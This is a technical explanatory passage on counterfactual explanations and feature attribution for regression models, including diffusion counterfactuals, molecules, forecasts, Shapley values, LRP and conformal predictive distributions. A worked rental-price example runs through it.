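Sometimes the question is about many predictions at once. A developer planning three flats with predicted rents of 800, 900 and 1,000 euros may want rents of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, without caring which flat gets which rent. Lei You and colleagues introduced distributional counterfactual explanations for such questions in 2025. The reference value becomes a distribution of outputs, and the counterfactual input becomes a changed group of inputs.

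Their method compares both outputs and inputs using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. For two equally large sets of numbers, the method sorts both and pairs them in order. The developer's rents differ from the target by 100 euros in each pair, so the average squared distance is 10,000. For inputs with several features, the method repeats this calculation along many directions and averages the results. It looks for a group whose outputs are close to the target distribution and whose inputs are close to the original ones, with statistical confidence that both distances stay within set limits.

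This objective doesn't depend on which cases change. Suppose the three flats have 58.9, 70 and 81.1 m², no balcony and condition 3. The developer can add 11.1 m² to each flat or 33.3 m² to the smallest. Either way, the flats end up at 70, 81.1 and 92.2 m², so both distances are identical. This is harmless for flats that are still being planned, but if the cases were borrowers, it would matter a great deal whether everyone made a small change or one person made a very large one.

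The original method needs a model with gradients. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps that method's objective but replaces the search. In each round, it calculates how much every case contributes to the total distance and selects the few that contribute most. It then generates several altered versions of this group and keeps the best one, or leaves the group unchanged if none is better. Limiting the number of cases per round keeps the search stable, but it doesn't limit how many people must change overall, because the selection can differ between rounds.

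Gu and colleagues tested DISCOVER on three datasets about credit and criminal reoffending, all classification tasks, using the model's score as the output. For models without gradients, DISCOVER came closest to the target distribution on two of the three. On the third, a dataset of home-equity loans, another method, GLOBE, came closer, with an output distance of 0.114 against DISCOVER's 0.160. But GLOBE moved the applicants' data much further from the original, with an input distance of 6.66 against DISCOVER's 0.05.

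## Counterfactual images, molecules and time series

A single pixel, unlike a balcony, means nothing by itself. Suppose a model predicts rents from photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 196,608 values in all. Suppose also that the model is linear and that changing any value by one step, out of 255, changes the predicted rent by one cent, up or down. To raise Anna's prediction from 900 to 1,000 euros, a search that minimises the squared distance would shift every value by about a twentieth of a step, which nobody could see. A photograph with a balcony added would be much further from the original by this measure.

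An input like this is an adversarial example, meaning that its changes are imperceptible or meaningless to a person but move the output a long way. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) warn that changing the input directly to search for counterfactuals, without a suitable constraint, can produce adversarial examples. The altered photograph is still a correct counterfactual because the model would return 1,000 euros for it, but Anna would learn nothing about flats from it.

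### Keeping the search among realistic inputs

The usual remedy is a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new inputs that resemble them. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, then uses a decoder to rebuild the image from the code. A search that changes the code instead of the pixels can reach only images that the decoder can produce.

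A diffusion model can serve as a filter instead. It learns to remove random noise from images step by step. The noisy image at step t is

x_t = √α_t × x₀ + √(1 − α_t) × ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t grows. The standard approach, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), is to add noise only up to an intermediate step and then remove it while steering towards the target. The noise erases fine patterns, including adversarial ones, but large shapes survive.

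A realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, point out that a model's output can vary erratically even among realistic inputs, so the smallest realistic change may exploit a quirk of that one model. They therefore check whether the change also works on a second, separately trained model.

### Diffusion counterfactuals for predicted ages

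Ha and Bender adapted two diffusion methods from classifiers to regression, replacing the target class with a reference value. They tested both on a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph.

The first method, AC-RE, works on the pixels:

1. Copy the photograph.
2. Add some noise to the copy and let a diffusion model remove it.
3. Run the age model on the filtered copy.
4. Adjust the copy's pixels to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the reference value. Repeat from step 2 until the prediction is close enough.
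5. Keep the changes only where they are largest, and let the diffusion model blend them into the original.

AC-RE adapts ACE, a method for classifiers, but omits its distance penalty. Ha and Bender found that the penalty kept the predicted age from changing.

The second method, Diff-AE-RE, uses a diffusion autoencoder, which gives each image two codes. The semantic code z holds high-level content such as the shape of the face, and the other code holds fine detail. The search changes only the semantic code, to a new code z′ that minimises

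(r(x̂′) − ỹ)² + 10⁻⁵ × Σ|zᵢ − z′ᵢ|

where x̂′ is the image decoded from z′ and r is the age model. Without the second term, the images changed drastically, sometimes in meaningless ways. When Ha and Bender penalised differences between pixels instead, both the face and the predicted age hardly changed.

The first test used artificial images of a red square on a grey background, with a model that predicts how red the square is. AC-RE came closer to the desired colour, with an average error of 0.13 against 0.167, and changed the background less. The main test used CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a reference value of 80 for people labelled young and 10 for people labelled old. The table includes ACE's results for a classifier of young and old faces.

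| Measure | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE | ACE (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a second age model (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.184 | – |
| FID, a measure of realism (lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 | 1.45 |
| Still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
| Facial attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 3.20 |

AC-RE mostly changes skin texture, so it alters fewer attributes and keeps the person recognisable. Diff-AE-RE changes face shape, teeth and accessories, and its images are more realistic. Recognition is a slightly unfair measure here, because anyone who aged 60 years would be harder to recognise.

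The first row is less encouraging. Ha and Bender scale ages from 0 to 1, and their models' usual error is about 0.05. The two age models disagree about the altered photographs by several times that much, so some of the change probably affects only the model being explained. The FID scores are also far worse than ACE's. Ha and Bender attribute this to the task, since a classifier's counterfactual only has to cross the boundary between young and old, while theirs has to reach 80 or 10. They did not report how the scores improve for closer reference values.

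Diff-AE-RE often added glasses to a young face to raise the model's predicted age. To check whether glasses alone had this effect, Ha and Bender added them to several portraits with a separate image editor. The predicted age rose by seven years on average, and by eleven in one case. The effect seemed stronger for men. Glasses are a spurious cue, since they may be more common among older people but do not make anyone older. The check is convincing despite the small sample because it did not rely on Diff-AE-RE.

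The reference value also determined which features Diff-AE-RE changed. For one person with a predicted age of 20, it mainly added an earring to reach 40. To reach 60, it changed the jaw, added wrinkles and reduced the hair, and to reach 80 it also thinned the lips and eyebrows. A counterfactual for the class "old" would not have shown that the earring mattered mostly between 20 and 40.

### Separating the predicted number from everything else

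In Diff-AE-RE, the semantic code mixes age with everything else about the face. Zhao and colleagues had already proposed a way to separate them, known as disentanglement. They train four networks together:

- An encoder turns the input into a code.
- An adversarial regressor tries to work out the model's prediction from the code. The encoder learns to make it fail, which removes information about the prediction from the code.
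- A decoder rebuilds the input from the code and the prediction.
- A discriminator tries to tell rebuilt inputs from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic results.

To produce a counterfactual, the method keeps the code and gives the decoder a different number. It moves this number in steps from the current prediction towards the reference value, for instance from 900 through 950 to 1,000 for Anna, and runs the original model on each result until the prediction is close enough to the reference value. Anna's code might record whether a flat is large and shabby or small and smart, because both kinds can have the same rent. The decoder would then return a more expensive flat of the same kind.

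Zhao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, where the model predicts the angle, and on the prices of used cars and houses. The target was always 0.2 above the current prediction on a normalised scale. Each column of the table compares the method with the best result from three other methods, so the method that produced the best result may differ between columns.

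| Data | Targets reached | Best other method | Seconds per case | Fastest other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 90.3% | 84.2% | 0.044 | 1.804 |
| Car prices | 89.5% | 70.9% | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| House prices | 91.2% | 85.3% | 0.008 | 0.095 |

The times exclude training the four networks. Two of the three other methods were also at a disadvantage because their software handles only classes, so Zhao and colleagues had to divide the predictions into 20 bins. The digits kept their handwriting style as they rotated, as intended.

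Zhao and colleagues concede that their method changes many features at once, because a small change to a code can alter the whole input. It is hard to tell from their figures how many features change. They define sparsity as the sum of the absolute changes and proximity as the square root of the summed squares, so sparsity can never be smaller than proximity. Yet for one method on car prices they report a sparsity of 0.014 and a proximity of 1.075, which means the two measures must be on different scales.

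Later work has mainly changed the generative model. Zhao and colleagues decoded small images of digits, whereas Ha and Bender's diffusion autoencoder produces detailed portraits. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) adds disentanglement to diffusion autoencoders. *CounterFlow* (2026) replaces diffusion with flow matching, a related technique that learns a continuous path from noise to data, but applies it to classes rather than predicted numbers.

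### Molecules

Molecules change in discrete steps, so gradients are of little direct use. But small molecules have few enough neighbours that a method can try thousands of them. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2022) does this with SELFIES, a notation in which every string represents a molecule whose atoms have permissible numbers of bonds.

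MMACE makes about 3,000 variants of a molecule by inserting, deleting or replacing up to two symbols, and runs the model on each. For regression, it keeps the variants whose prediction is higher or lower than the original's by at least a chosen amount (the "at least ε away" target set). It then groups these variants by structure and returns the one most similar to the original from each group, so that the explanations differ from one another.

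Wellawatte and colleagues applied MMACE to a neural network that predicts solubility in water, and required counterfactuals to change the prediction by 1 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of ten. For the molecule they show, the counterfactuals suggested that the prediction depends on an ester group, the parts that accept hydrogen bonds, and the length of the carbon chain. They give examples but do not measure how often the method succeeds in regression.

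The quality of the counterfactuals depends heavily on which changes are permitted. With five changes instead of one or two, almost no variant still resembled the original. When Wellawatte and colleagues allowed every symbol in the training data, the best counterfactual contained a copper ion. It met the target but gave no insight into the original molecule, so they recommend allowing only nine common elements. Even then, a variant may be too unstable to make. MMACE can avoid this by searching PubChem, a database of known compounds, but the results are less similar to the original.

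Chemists often want to learn about solubility itself, not only about the model. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore ask whether the true value changes along with the prediction. They draw an interval around each true value, extending it on either side by the model's error, and call a counterfactual truthful if its interval does not overlap the original's. In the earlier causal example, Anna's flat had a true rent of 930 euros and a prediction of 900, so its interval runs from 900 to 960. The renovated flat had a true rent of 985 and a prediction of 1,000, so its interval runs from 970 to 1,000. The two intervals do not overlap, so the counterfactual is truthful.

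Teufel and colleagues tested how often counterfactuals for molecules are truthful. They had their models predict logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between an oily liquid and water, because software can calculate the version of logP they used for any molecule. They listed every valid molecule one edit away from the original and took the ten with the largest predicted change. Up to 95% of these counterfactuals were truthful, but only 77% were with a slightly less accurate type of model. The share would probably be lower for measured solubility, because the models predicted it less well than logP, which they predicted almost perfectly.

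Diffusion models can make larger edits. In *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2025) took 200 molecules whose logP was outside the interval from 1.7 to 3.8 and tried to edit them so that it fell inside. With little noise, 59% of the results were valid molecules, and 32% of those reached the interval. With ten times as many noise steps, only 16% were valid, but 50% of those reached it. The overall success rate fell from about 19% to 8%, and the molecules resembled the originals less.

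### Forecasts

A forecasting model returns a number for each future time step, so the target set becomes a band with a lower and an upper limit at every step. Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, look for changes to the past values that would bring the whole forecast into the band. Their method, ForecastCF, makes these changes using gradients and ignores forecast steps that are already inside the band. If a model forecast Anna's rent at 940, 985 and 1,010 euros for the next three months and the band ran from 980 to 1,020, only the first month would count, and the search would pull its forecast towards 1,000, the middle of the band. Any month whose forecast left the band during the search would count again.

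Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on six datasets with four neural networks. In all 24 combinations, it brought more of the forecast into the band than either of two simple alternatives. One alternative used the training series whose later values came closest to the middle of the band, and the other shifted the whole original series. One dataset contained 24 hours of blood pressure measurements from heart patients, and the networks forecast the next eight hours. With one network, ForecastCF brought 94% of the forecast values into the band, compared with 64% and 55% for the alternatives, and left about 85% of the past values essentially unchanged.

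Wang and colleagues describe such changes as potentially actionable, and give marketing campaigns that raise sales as an example. But the explanation only shows which past sales figures would have led to a different forecast. A shop can use it only if a similar change would work in the future.

Their bands also depended on the series being explained, for example by starting near its median. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, object that this makes the target easier to reach. When they set bands independently of the individual series, ForecastCF brought only 32% to 85% of the forecast values inside the bands, depending on the data and the model. On a dataset of cash withdrawals, it brought 32% to 62% inside, compared with over 99% in the original tests. The forecasting models also differed, so the bands may not explain the whole drop.

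ConTex, the method developed by Voets and colleagues, trains one network to produce counterfactuals for any series and band. For each past time step, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether to change the value and another for how much, and ConTex adds their product to the series. Voets and colleagues report higher validity than ForecastCF in all 16 combinations of data and model, with 68% to almost 100% of the values inside the band. ConTex takes up to 70 minutes to train and then about 0.007 seconds per series, while ForecastCF took 32 to 108 seconds in a comparison on the cash withdrawals.

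ConTex usually makes larger changes than ForecastCF, and it doesn't explicitly require the new history to be plausible. Retrieving a real series from the data did almost as well on average, with 89% of the values inside the band against 91% for ConTex. A retrieved history is realistic, but it usually differs from the original at most time steps, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

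## Dividing the gap to the reference value among the features

When two inputs differ in many places, a list of the differences does not show which of them matter. An attribution does, because it gives every feature an amount. For the amounts to explain why the prediction is f(x) rather than ỹ, they have to add up to the gap:

Σ Rᵢ = f(x) − ỹ

Letzgus and colleagues call this property conservation, and it keeps the amounts in the unit of the prediction. Some common scores lack it. For example, the sensitivity of the predicted rent to area is 9 euros per square metre for every flat, which is not a share of any flat's rent. One can scale any set of scores to add up to the gap, but Letzgus and colleagues doubt that the results would reflect what each feature contributed.

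### One gap, several divisions

For a linear model, the amounts wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) from the first section always add up to the gap between the predictions for the actual input and the reference input x̃. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats them as the canonical attribution for such models. So for the rent model, we only have to choose the reference input. The table shows three choices, including an average flat in Anna's district, which has 60 m², half a balcony and condition 3.

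| Reference input | Predicted rent | Gap | Area | Balcony | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District average (60, 0.5, 3) | 840 | +60 | +90 | −30 | 0 |
| Renovated flat (70, 1, 4) | 1,000 | −100 | 0 | −60 | −40 |
| Neighbour's flat (90, 0, 1) | 1,000 | −100 | −180 | 0 | +80 |

The reference value determines the size of the gap, but not how to divide it among the features. The renovated flat and the neighbour's flat have the same predicted rent, yet the two divisions have no amounts in common. Both are correct, although the condition of Anna's flat lowers her predicted rent by 40 euros compared with the renovated flat and raises it by 80 euros compared with the neighbour's.

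Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the reference input matters in a real regression problem. Their neural network takes a map of one year's surface air temperatures, divided into 10,512 grid cells. It predicts the global average temperature that outside influences such as greenhouse gases would produce, without that year's natural fluctuations. It predicted 15.4 °C for a simulated map of 2022. They divided this prediction among the grid cells using four reference maps.

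| Reference map | Prediction (°C) | Gap (°C) | Where the largest amounts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 | +15.4 | Between 55° south and 55° north |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | +1.3 | Mid-latitudes, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |

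With a map of zeros as the reference, the attributions mainly show that the Earth is warmer than 0 °C because the tropics and subtropics store heat. The Himalayas contribute little to that gap, but they are among the most important regions for the gap to the nineteenth-century reference. Mamalakis and colleagues used two attribution methods, which gave almost identical results when the reference map was the same. They warn that anyone who compares methods using different reference inputs may mistake a difference between questions for a difference between methods.

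### Sharing out a joint effect

If features interact, we can reasonably divide the gap in several ways, even with a fixed reference input. In the earlier auction, the higher of two bids (1,100 and 900) sets the price. If the reference input is two bids of zero, the higher bid adds 1,100 to the price when we count it first, but only 200 when we count it after the bid of 900.

To compute Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, one starts from the reference input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders of switching.

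| Order | Added by the higher bid | Added by the lower bid |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bid first | 1,100 | 0 |
| Lower bid first | 200 | 900 |
| Average | 650 | 450 |

Shapley values are the only way to divide the gap that meets four conditions. The amounts add up to the gap, features with identical effects get identical amounts, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the amounts for a sum of two models are the sums of the amounts for each model. But the number of feature combinations to evaluate doubles with every additional feature, and Letzgus and colleagues consider exact Shapley values infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 features.

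Integrated gradients, a method that needs less computation, moves all the features together along a straight line from the reference input to their actual values and adds up the effect of each feature's small steps. On the line from two zero bids to 1,100 and 900, the higher bid is always ahead, so the method attributes the whole 1,100 to it. It attributes nothing to the lower bid because that bid doesn't set the price anywhere on the line.

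Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the input. A single backward pass is enough, so LRP is practical even for large image models. One can write the auction as a small network with three neurons:

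price = ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the bids and ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In one version of LRP, a setting γ determines how strongly the method favours positive contributions. With γ = 0, LRP gives the bidders 1,100 and 0, like integrated gradients. With a very large γ, it gives them 650 and 450, like Shapley values. Letzgus and colleagues report that a larger γ generally brings LRP closer to Shapley values.

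### Why subtracting the reference value is not enough

Now suppose the seller asks why the price is 1,100 rather than the minimum of 1,000. Explaining g(x) = f(x) − 1,000 instead of f leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because they are averages of differences between predictions, and the constant cancels out of every difference. With two zero bids as the reference input, the bidders still receive 650 and 450, although the gap is only 100. In a neural network, subtracting 1,000 changes only the bias, the constant that the last layer adds to its output. LRP normally leaves biases unexplained, so its amounts stay the same too.

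Correcting the amounts afterwards doesn't help much. Deducting 500 from each bidder's amount leaves 150 and −50. Scaling the original amounts down to total 100 gives about 59 and 41, which credits 41 of the seller's surplus to a bidder who would not have paid the minimum price.

Another option is to choose a new reference input with a price of 1,000, but many inputs have that price. If both reference bids are 1,000, the Shapley values are 100 for the higher bidder and 0 for the lower. If the higher bidder's reference bid is zero and the lower bidder's is 1,000, they are 150 and −50.

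Letzgus and colleagues therefore also consider clipping, which replaces all negative values of g with zero:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

Two zero bids now give zero, so they can remain the reference input. The higher bid adds 100 whether we count it first or last, and the lower bid never adds anything. The shares are 100 and 0, as the seller would expect.

However, clipping works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction (or, in a mirrored version, between a negative prediction and zero). Anna's reference value of 1,000 euros is above her prediction of 900, so the clipped function would be zero for her flat, leaving nothing to divide among the features.

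None of this is necessary if the reference value the user cares about is zero. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies LRP to a model whose output is the change in a muscle's activation, so zero means no change.

### Retraining and restructuring

For neural networks, Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to make LRP explain the gap to a chosen reference value.

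**Retraining** produces a second network that predicts f(x) − ỹ for cases within a chosen band of predictions. The easiest way for this network to fit the new values is to subtract ỹ from its last bias, which would leave the explanation unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues therefore recommend freezing that bias. Retraining requires suitable data and must be repeated for each new reference value. The second network may also start relying on a misleading cue that the original ignored, or stop relying on one that the original used. In the second case, the explanation would hide a fault in the model people actually use.

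**Restructuring** avoids training by rewriting the last layers so that the network returns exactly f(x) − ỹ. It requires a network that ends with a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer, which multiplies each neuron's activation aⱼ by a weight wⱼ and sums the results.

1. Express the reference value as a set of reference activations ãⱼ, such that Σ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. Many sets satisfy this equation. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by "flooding", which sets ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t) and adjusts the level t, the same for all neurons, until the equation holds.
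2. Replace each neuron with three. After the first step, every neuron has a constant subtracted from its output, which LRP cannot handle directly. The following identity turns it into a combination of ordinary ReLU neurons, where z is the neuron's input:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

Flooding leaves each neuron with at most t of its activation to explain. This reduces the large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, and leaves the small ones unchanged. In the auction network, the activation is 2,000 for the neuron that represents the sum of the bids and 200 for the neuron that represents the higher bid's lead. These are multiplied by ½, so they contribute 1,000 and 100 to the price of 1,100. For a reference value of 1,000, the level t is 100, so each neuron keeps an activation of 100 and accounts for 50 of the gap. The higher bid's lead now makes up half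 of what LRP explains, instead of an eleventh.

LRP must still pass these amounts on to the bidders. If it uses a very large γ and ignores biases, it splits the 50 from the sum in proportion to the bids, 27.5 to 22.5, and gives the other 50 to the higher bidder. The next table compares the result with the alternatives.

| Method | Higher bidder | Lower bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with clipping | 100 | 0 |
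| Restructuring | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Scaling the original amounts | 59 | 41 |
| Deducting the same from both | 150 | −50 |

Restructuring is an improvement on scaling here, but it still gives the lower bidder more than a fifth of the surplus.

### How well they work

Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five datasets with 4 to 13 features each, including an auction with eight bidders, diabetes progression and Boston house prices. They used three reference values for each dataset and treated Shapley values with clipping as the correct answer. They scored each method by its squared error divided by the error of random amounts with the same total, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

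Overall, the error was about 22% lower for restructuring than for scaling, and 17% lower for retraining. Restructuring's advantage ranged from 15% on the auction to 34% on a synthetic nonlinear problem. Retraining improved on scaling by only 3% for the Boston houses. But it was more accurate than restructuring in 6 of the 15 combinations of dataset and reference value, so the ranking of restructuring above retraining is not very firm. Restructuring's error was still considerable, between 0.12 and 0.37 in most combinations and 0.61 for the Boston houses with the highest reference value. Deducting the same amount from every feature was often worse than chance.

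These tests included only predictions at least as high as the reference value, because clipping requires it. They therefore provide no evidence on questions like Anna's, about why a number is lower than expected.

Such questions do arise in another test, which used the age model from the earlier example of the 96-year-old. Letzgus and colleagues restructured this model for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. When the reference value was above the predicted age, they had to modify the flooding formula to treat positive and negative weights differently. For a 50-year-old compared with 40, hardly any part of the face received a large amount of the gap. They take this to mean that the face is typical for its age group, although a small gap leaves little to distribute in any case. For a baby compared with age 10, the region around the eyes mattered most. With higher reference values, the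 area of the baby's hat became more important and seemed to raise the predicted age, perhaps because the hat looked like white hair. They did not report removing the hat to check this. Ha and Bender later ran a similar check on the effect of glasses by adding them.

These images also call for caution because Letzgus and colleagues used an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions in the layers that process the image. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that such rules suit finding evidence for a class but can distort the explanation of a predicted number, which often results from opposing effects.

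The last test applied retraining to a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Chemists expect most of this energy to be in the bonds, and more of it in double bonds than in single ones. With zero as the reference value, the attribution assigned much of the energy to the atoms, which made the bonds hard to tell apart. After the network was retrained with the single-bond average mentioned earlier as the reference value, the double bond and the ring of paracetamol stood out clearly. Across 100 molecules, the atoms' share also fell.

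Letzgus and colleagues then stretched one bond in another molecule by 0.4 ångströms. Only the attribution from the retrained network showed a clear change at that bond. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts, while the retrained one predicted 2.46. They had almost the same accuracy on ordinary molecules, so the difference appeared only when the input was unusual. The retrained network's attribution may therefore be clearer partly because it explains a different model.

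### Shapley values as a yardstick

Using Shapley values as the correct answer is also open to question, partly because clipping can change them. Suppose Anna asks why her predicted rent is 900 rather than 840 euros, and we use clipping with an imaginary flat of (0, 0, 0) as the reference input, which has a predicted rent of 150 euros. Adding either the 630 euros for area or the 120 for condition leaves the rent below 840, and only both together bring it to 900, so area and condition each get a Shapley value of 30 euros. This equal split comes entirely from the clipping, because the rent model has no interactions and area adds over five times as much as condition. When the reference was the average flat in the district, the same gap of 60 euros was divided into +90 for area and −30 for the balcony.

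Even without clipping, there is more than one kind of Shapley value. The calculation needs a prediction for cases where only some features are known. It can fill in the others with values from the reference data regardless of what is known, or with values that are typical given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

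Suppose that flats without a balcony in Anna's district average 50 m², that those with one average 70 m², and that 90% of the 70 m² flats have a balcony. Condition is unrelated to either. If we ignore these relationships, the gap of 60 euros consists of +90 for area and −30 for the balcony, as before. If we take them into account, it consists of +147 for area and −87 for the balcony. The balcony's contribution is now more negative because flats without one tend to be smaller. But the model adds only 60 euros for a balcony, so the −87 partly reflects the local housing stock.

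Disagreements of this kind are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that researchers should report the reference and the other assumptions along with the amounts.

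Higgs and colleagues compared explanations with known physics instead of Shapley values. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection with three variables. From the system's equations alone, they calculated what three kinds of explanation should look like: sensitivities, attributions with a built-in reference, such as LRP, and attributions with a reference that the user chooses, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. The network's explanations of each kind mostly agreed with the calculated ones, but sensitivities were almost uncorrelated with attributions that have a built-in reference (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02).

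If LRP and Shapley values belong to different families, part of the error that Letzgus and colleagues measured may come from comparing answers to different questions. Restructuring and retraining are meant to reduce this difference, but a comparison with Shapley values cannot separate what remains of it from real mistakes. Reference explanations computed from known physical equations avoid this problem, but nobody has such equations for rents. Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's explanations could be furthest from the physical ones where its forecasts were best, so an accurate prediction does not guarantee a physically realistic attribution.

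### Real cases and counterfactuals as the reference

Much of the later work keeps the usual attribution methods and looks for better reference inputs. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes using the real cases whose predictions are closest to the reference value. He mainly considers the average prediction, but notes that one can use a decision threshold or another meaningful number instead. Shapley values allow this because the amounts for a group of reference inputs, known as the background, are the averages of the amounts for each input.

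If the only flats near 1,000 euros were the renovated flat and the neighbour's, Anna's gap of −100 would consist of −90 for area, −30 for the balcony and +20 for condition. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which covers changes in measures such as ratios, similarly recommends a distribution of references when a single reference would be noisy or arbitrary.

Replacing the group with its average member can give the wrong reference value in a nonlinear model. Hentschel illustrates this with the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input, (0, 0), is 1, so using that input as the reference means explaining the gap to 1 instead of the gap to 2.

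Even when the gap is right, its division among the features depends on the choice of reference. Hentschel compared a single constructed input with a group of 101 observed cases, both with a prediction of 2. Over a million predictions, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ averaged 1.68 and −1.62 with the constructed input, but 0.62 and −0.56 with the observed cases. His *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (2026) applies the same approach to integrated gradients.

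There may be few real cases near the reference value to use as a background. When there are too few, Hentschel widens the band and recommends reporting how far the group's average prediction is from the intended number. The calculation also still combines some features of Anna's flat with some of another flat's, and these mixtures may not resemble any real flat.

Counterfactual inputs can also serve as the background. Counterfactual SHAP, a method for classifiers that Hentschel discusses, generates counterfactuals near the decision boundary and calculates Shapley values relative to them. The closer the counterfactuals are to the boundary, the closer the sum of the amounts is to the gap between the prediction and the boundary. For a predicted number, the amounts add up to the gap if and only if the counterfactuals' predictions average ỹ. A target set such as "at least 1,000" does not ensure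 this. The flat that WhatIf found for Anna, with 74 m², a balcony and condition 4, has a predicted rent of 1,036 euros, so the amounts calculated relative to it add up to −136 instead of −100.

Counterfactuals are usually chosen to be close to the case being explained, so that few features differ. Hentschel's background is the same for every case, so explanations of different flats are easier to compare. Anna would probably prefer counterfactuals if she were planning a renovation, while a landlord comparing 50 flats might prefer the common background.

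A simpler way to get feature importance from counterfactuals is to count how often each feature changes. Albini and colleagues (2023) examined when such counts are equivalent to Shapley values with a counterfactual background, and found that naive use of counterfactuals can mislead. For example, both of the 1,000-euro flats differ from Anna's in condition, while area and balcony each differ in only one, so counting would rank condition first. But condition has the smallest average amount of the three, +20 euros, because it lowers her rent in one comparison and raises it in the other.

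Attribution can also shorten a counterfactual. Relative to the flat that WhatIf found, Anna's amounts are −36 euros for area, −60 for the balcony and −40 for condition. Copying only the two features with the largest amounts, the balcony and the condition, gives the same 1,000-euro flat that NICE found by trying one change at a time. This always works in the rent model, because each amount is exactly what copying that feature would add. When features interact, a Shapley value averages over many combinations, so one has to rerun the model to check that the shortened counterfactual still reaches the target set.

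## Uncertainty about the prediction and the suggested change

Anna's question doesn't account for error in the model's prediction. If flats with a predicted rent of 900 euros often rent for 1,000, her gap of −100 euros may be no more than that error. Advice based on the model is uncertain for the same reason, since a renovation that raises the predicted rent to 1,000 euros may not raise the actual rent that far.

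A first check is to compare the gap with the model's errors on flats outside its training data. Suppose there are nine such flats, and that subtracting the predicted rent from the actual rent gives these residuals:

−130, −90, −60, −30, 0, 20, 60, 110, 150

The average size of these errors is about 72 euros, which is less than Anna's gap. But two of the nine flats rented for over 100 euros more than the model predicted, so an error could account for the whole gap.

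### From residuals to probabilities

A conformal predictive distribution turns such residuals into a probability for every possible outcome. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, describe a version that needs only one trained model and some calibration cases, which are cases kept out of training, like the nine flats. Adding each residual to Anna's prediction of 900 gives nine possible rents:

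770, 810, 840, 870, 900, 920, 960, 1,010, 1,050

If Anna's flat comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from lowest to highest. Her true rent therefore has a one in ten chance of falling into each of the ten ranges that these values separate. Seven ranges lie entirely below 1,000, and 1,000 itself is inside the eighth, so the probability that her true rent is at most 1,000 lies between 0.7 and 0.8. In general, with q calibration cases and a rent y between the i-th value and the next,

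Q(y) = (i + τ) / (q + 1)

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes the probabilities exactly right over many cases. With 500 calibration cases instead of nine, the uncertainty due to τ would be only about 0.002.

Adding a balcony and improving the condition to 4 raises the predicted rent to 1,000 euros and each of the nine values by 100. Because the fifth value is now exactly 1,000, the probability of a rent of at most 1,000 euros lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Anna therefore has only about an even chance of exceeding the reference value, even though the prediction reaches it. For a chance of at least 80%, she would need a predicted rent above 1,090 euros. Renovation cannot raise the prediction that far, since a balcony and condition 5 bring it to 1,040 euros, which gives her a 60–70% chance of a rent above 1,000.

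The predicted rent is more uncertain here than the predicted increase. If her flat rents for 30 euros more than predicted because of its view, it will probably still do so after the renovation. The accuracy of the predicted 100 euro increase then depends only on whether the model is right about how much a balcony and a better condition add to the rent.

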